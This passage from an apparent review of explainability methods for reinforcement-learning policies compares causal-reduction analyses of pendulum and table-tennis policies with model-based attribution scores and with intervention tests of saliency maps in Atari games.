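In the pendulum task, a motor has to swing a pendulum up and balance it, but is too weak to lift it directly. Kekić and colleagues studied two trained policies. They disturbed the torque for the first 75 of 200 steps and explained the reward over the remaining steps.

Policy A did better when the pendulum started on the right and swung clockwise than when it started on the left and swung counterclockwise. The conference slides for *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (2026) report average rewards of −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04. This was surprising because the task is symmetric. The starting angle is random, so no confounder can explain the difference. An earlier version of the method, from *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023), missed this pattern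 because it requires τ and ω to be linear. A linear function can show that a higher angle is better or worse on average, but not that two separate groups of swings lead to different rewards.

For policy B, the learned ω indicated that a more negative torque would raise the reward, especially towards the end of the disturbed period. The likely reason, seen in recorded episodes, is that the policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then drove it through a full turn to recover. The linear version found this problem too.

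In the table-tennis task, a simulated robot arm with artificial muscles had to return balls to a target on the other side of the table. Rewards were high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low when it swung forward too early. Balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net were harder to return. Of 400 missed balls, more passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outer side than on the inner side, which fits this account.

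Padding the episodes to equal length makes the table-tennis results harder to interpret. An episode ends when the racket hits the ball, usually between steps 90 and 100, but a miss lasts until about step 130. The researchers filled the remaining steps of shorter episodes with zeros, so nonzero values after step 100 indicate a probable miss. τ could use these values to detect the outcome instead of identifying its cause. The findings about the swing are less likely to be affected because they come from earlier steps, around the time of contact.

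### Intervening in a model or in the running system

Wang and colleagues intervene only in a fitted model, so they need no new trials. Their irrigation model used just 1,000 recorded episodes. Their method can also score variables that nobody can control, such as rainfall. But every score depends on the assumptions that the graph is correct, the noise is additive and there are no hidden confounders. The method also replaces the policy with a function fitted to its recorded actions, so an error in that function could be mistaken for a property of the policy.

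Kekić and colleagues sample their disturbances at random, so no hidden variable can confound the effect of a disturbance on the reward, and estimating this effect does not require a graph of how the features affect one another.

The states lack this protection because the disturbances influence them but do not randomise them. For example, a difficult ball might cause the robot both to swing early and to miss. Early swings would then be correlated with low rewards even if better timing would not have saved those points. Requiring consistency under disturbances limits this error but cannot rule it out when τ is not unique.

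Running the system also takes many trials. For each policy, the researchers used 100,000 different sets of disturbances and ran 100 episodes with each, for ten million episodes in all. For the pendulum this comes to two billion steps, 2,000 times as many as the policy needed for training, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a real robot. The disturbances were also only about as strong as the policies could tolerate without a noticeable drop in performance, so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

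### Testing explanations on new interventions

Wang and colleagues count a score as correct if it equals the amount the action would have changed had the feature been different. To support their scores, they use the small model, whose equations are known, and argue that the results in the other tasks make sense. They do not change a feature in the environment and check whether the policy's action changes as predicted. This check would be easy to run for the car in a simulator, although moving the car and moving the endpoint would test different arrows in the causal graph.

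Kekić and colleagues consider an explanation correct if the small model responds to disturbances as the full system does, so an explanation makes testable predictions. They set aside a tenth of the data for testing. For policy A, the test episodes with the highest and lowest predicted rewards showed the two kinds of swing described above. This illustrates what the model learned but does not measure the accuracy of its predictions, and they report no prediction error on new disturbances for either the pendulum or the robot. Disturbances of a different kind, such as a constant push in one direction, would be a harder test than new random ones.

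In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that researchers had based on saliency maps, and found that only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested such explanations by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the wall sideways, the highlighting did not reliably move with the gap.

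In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the score on the screen. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by replacing it with random numbers or making it count down. Each change reduced the agent's reward, but by different amounts. The saliency maps stayed nearly the same, so they did not show which changes would reduce the reward most.
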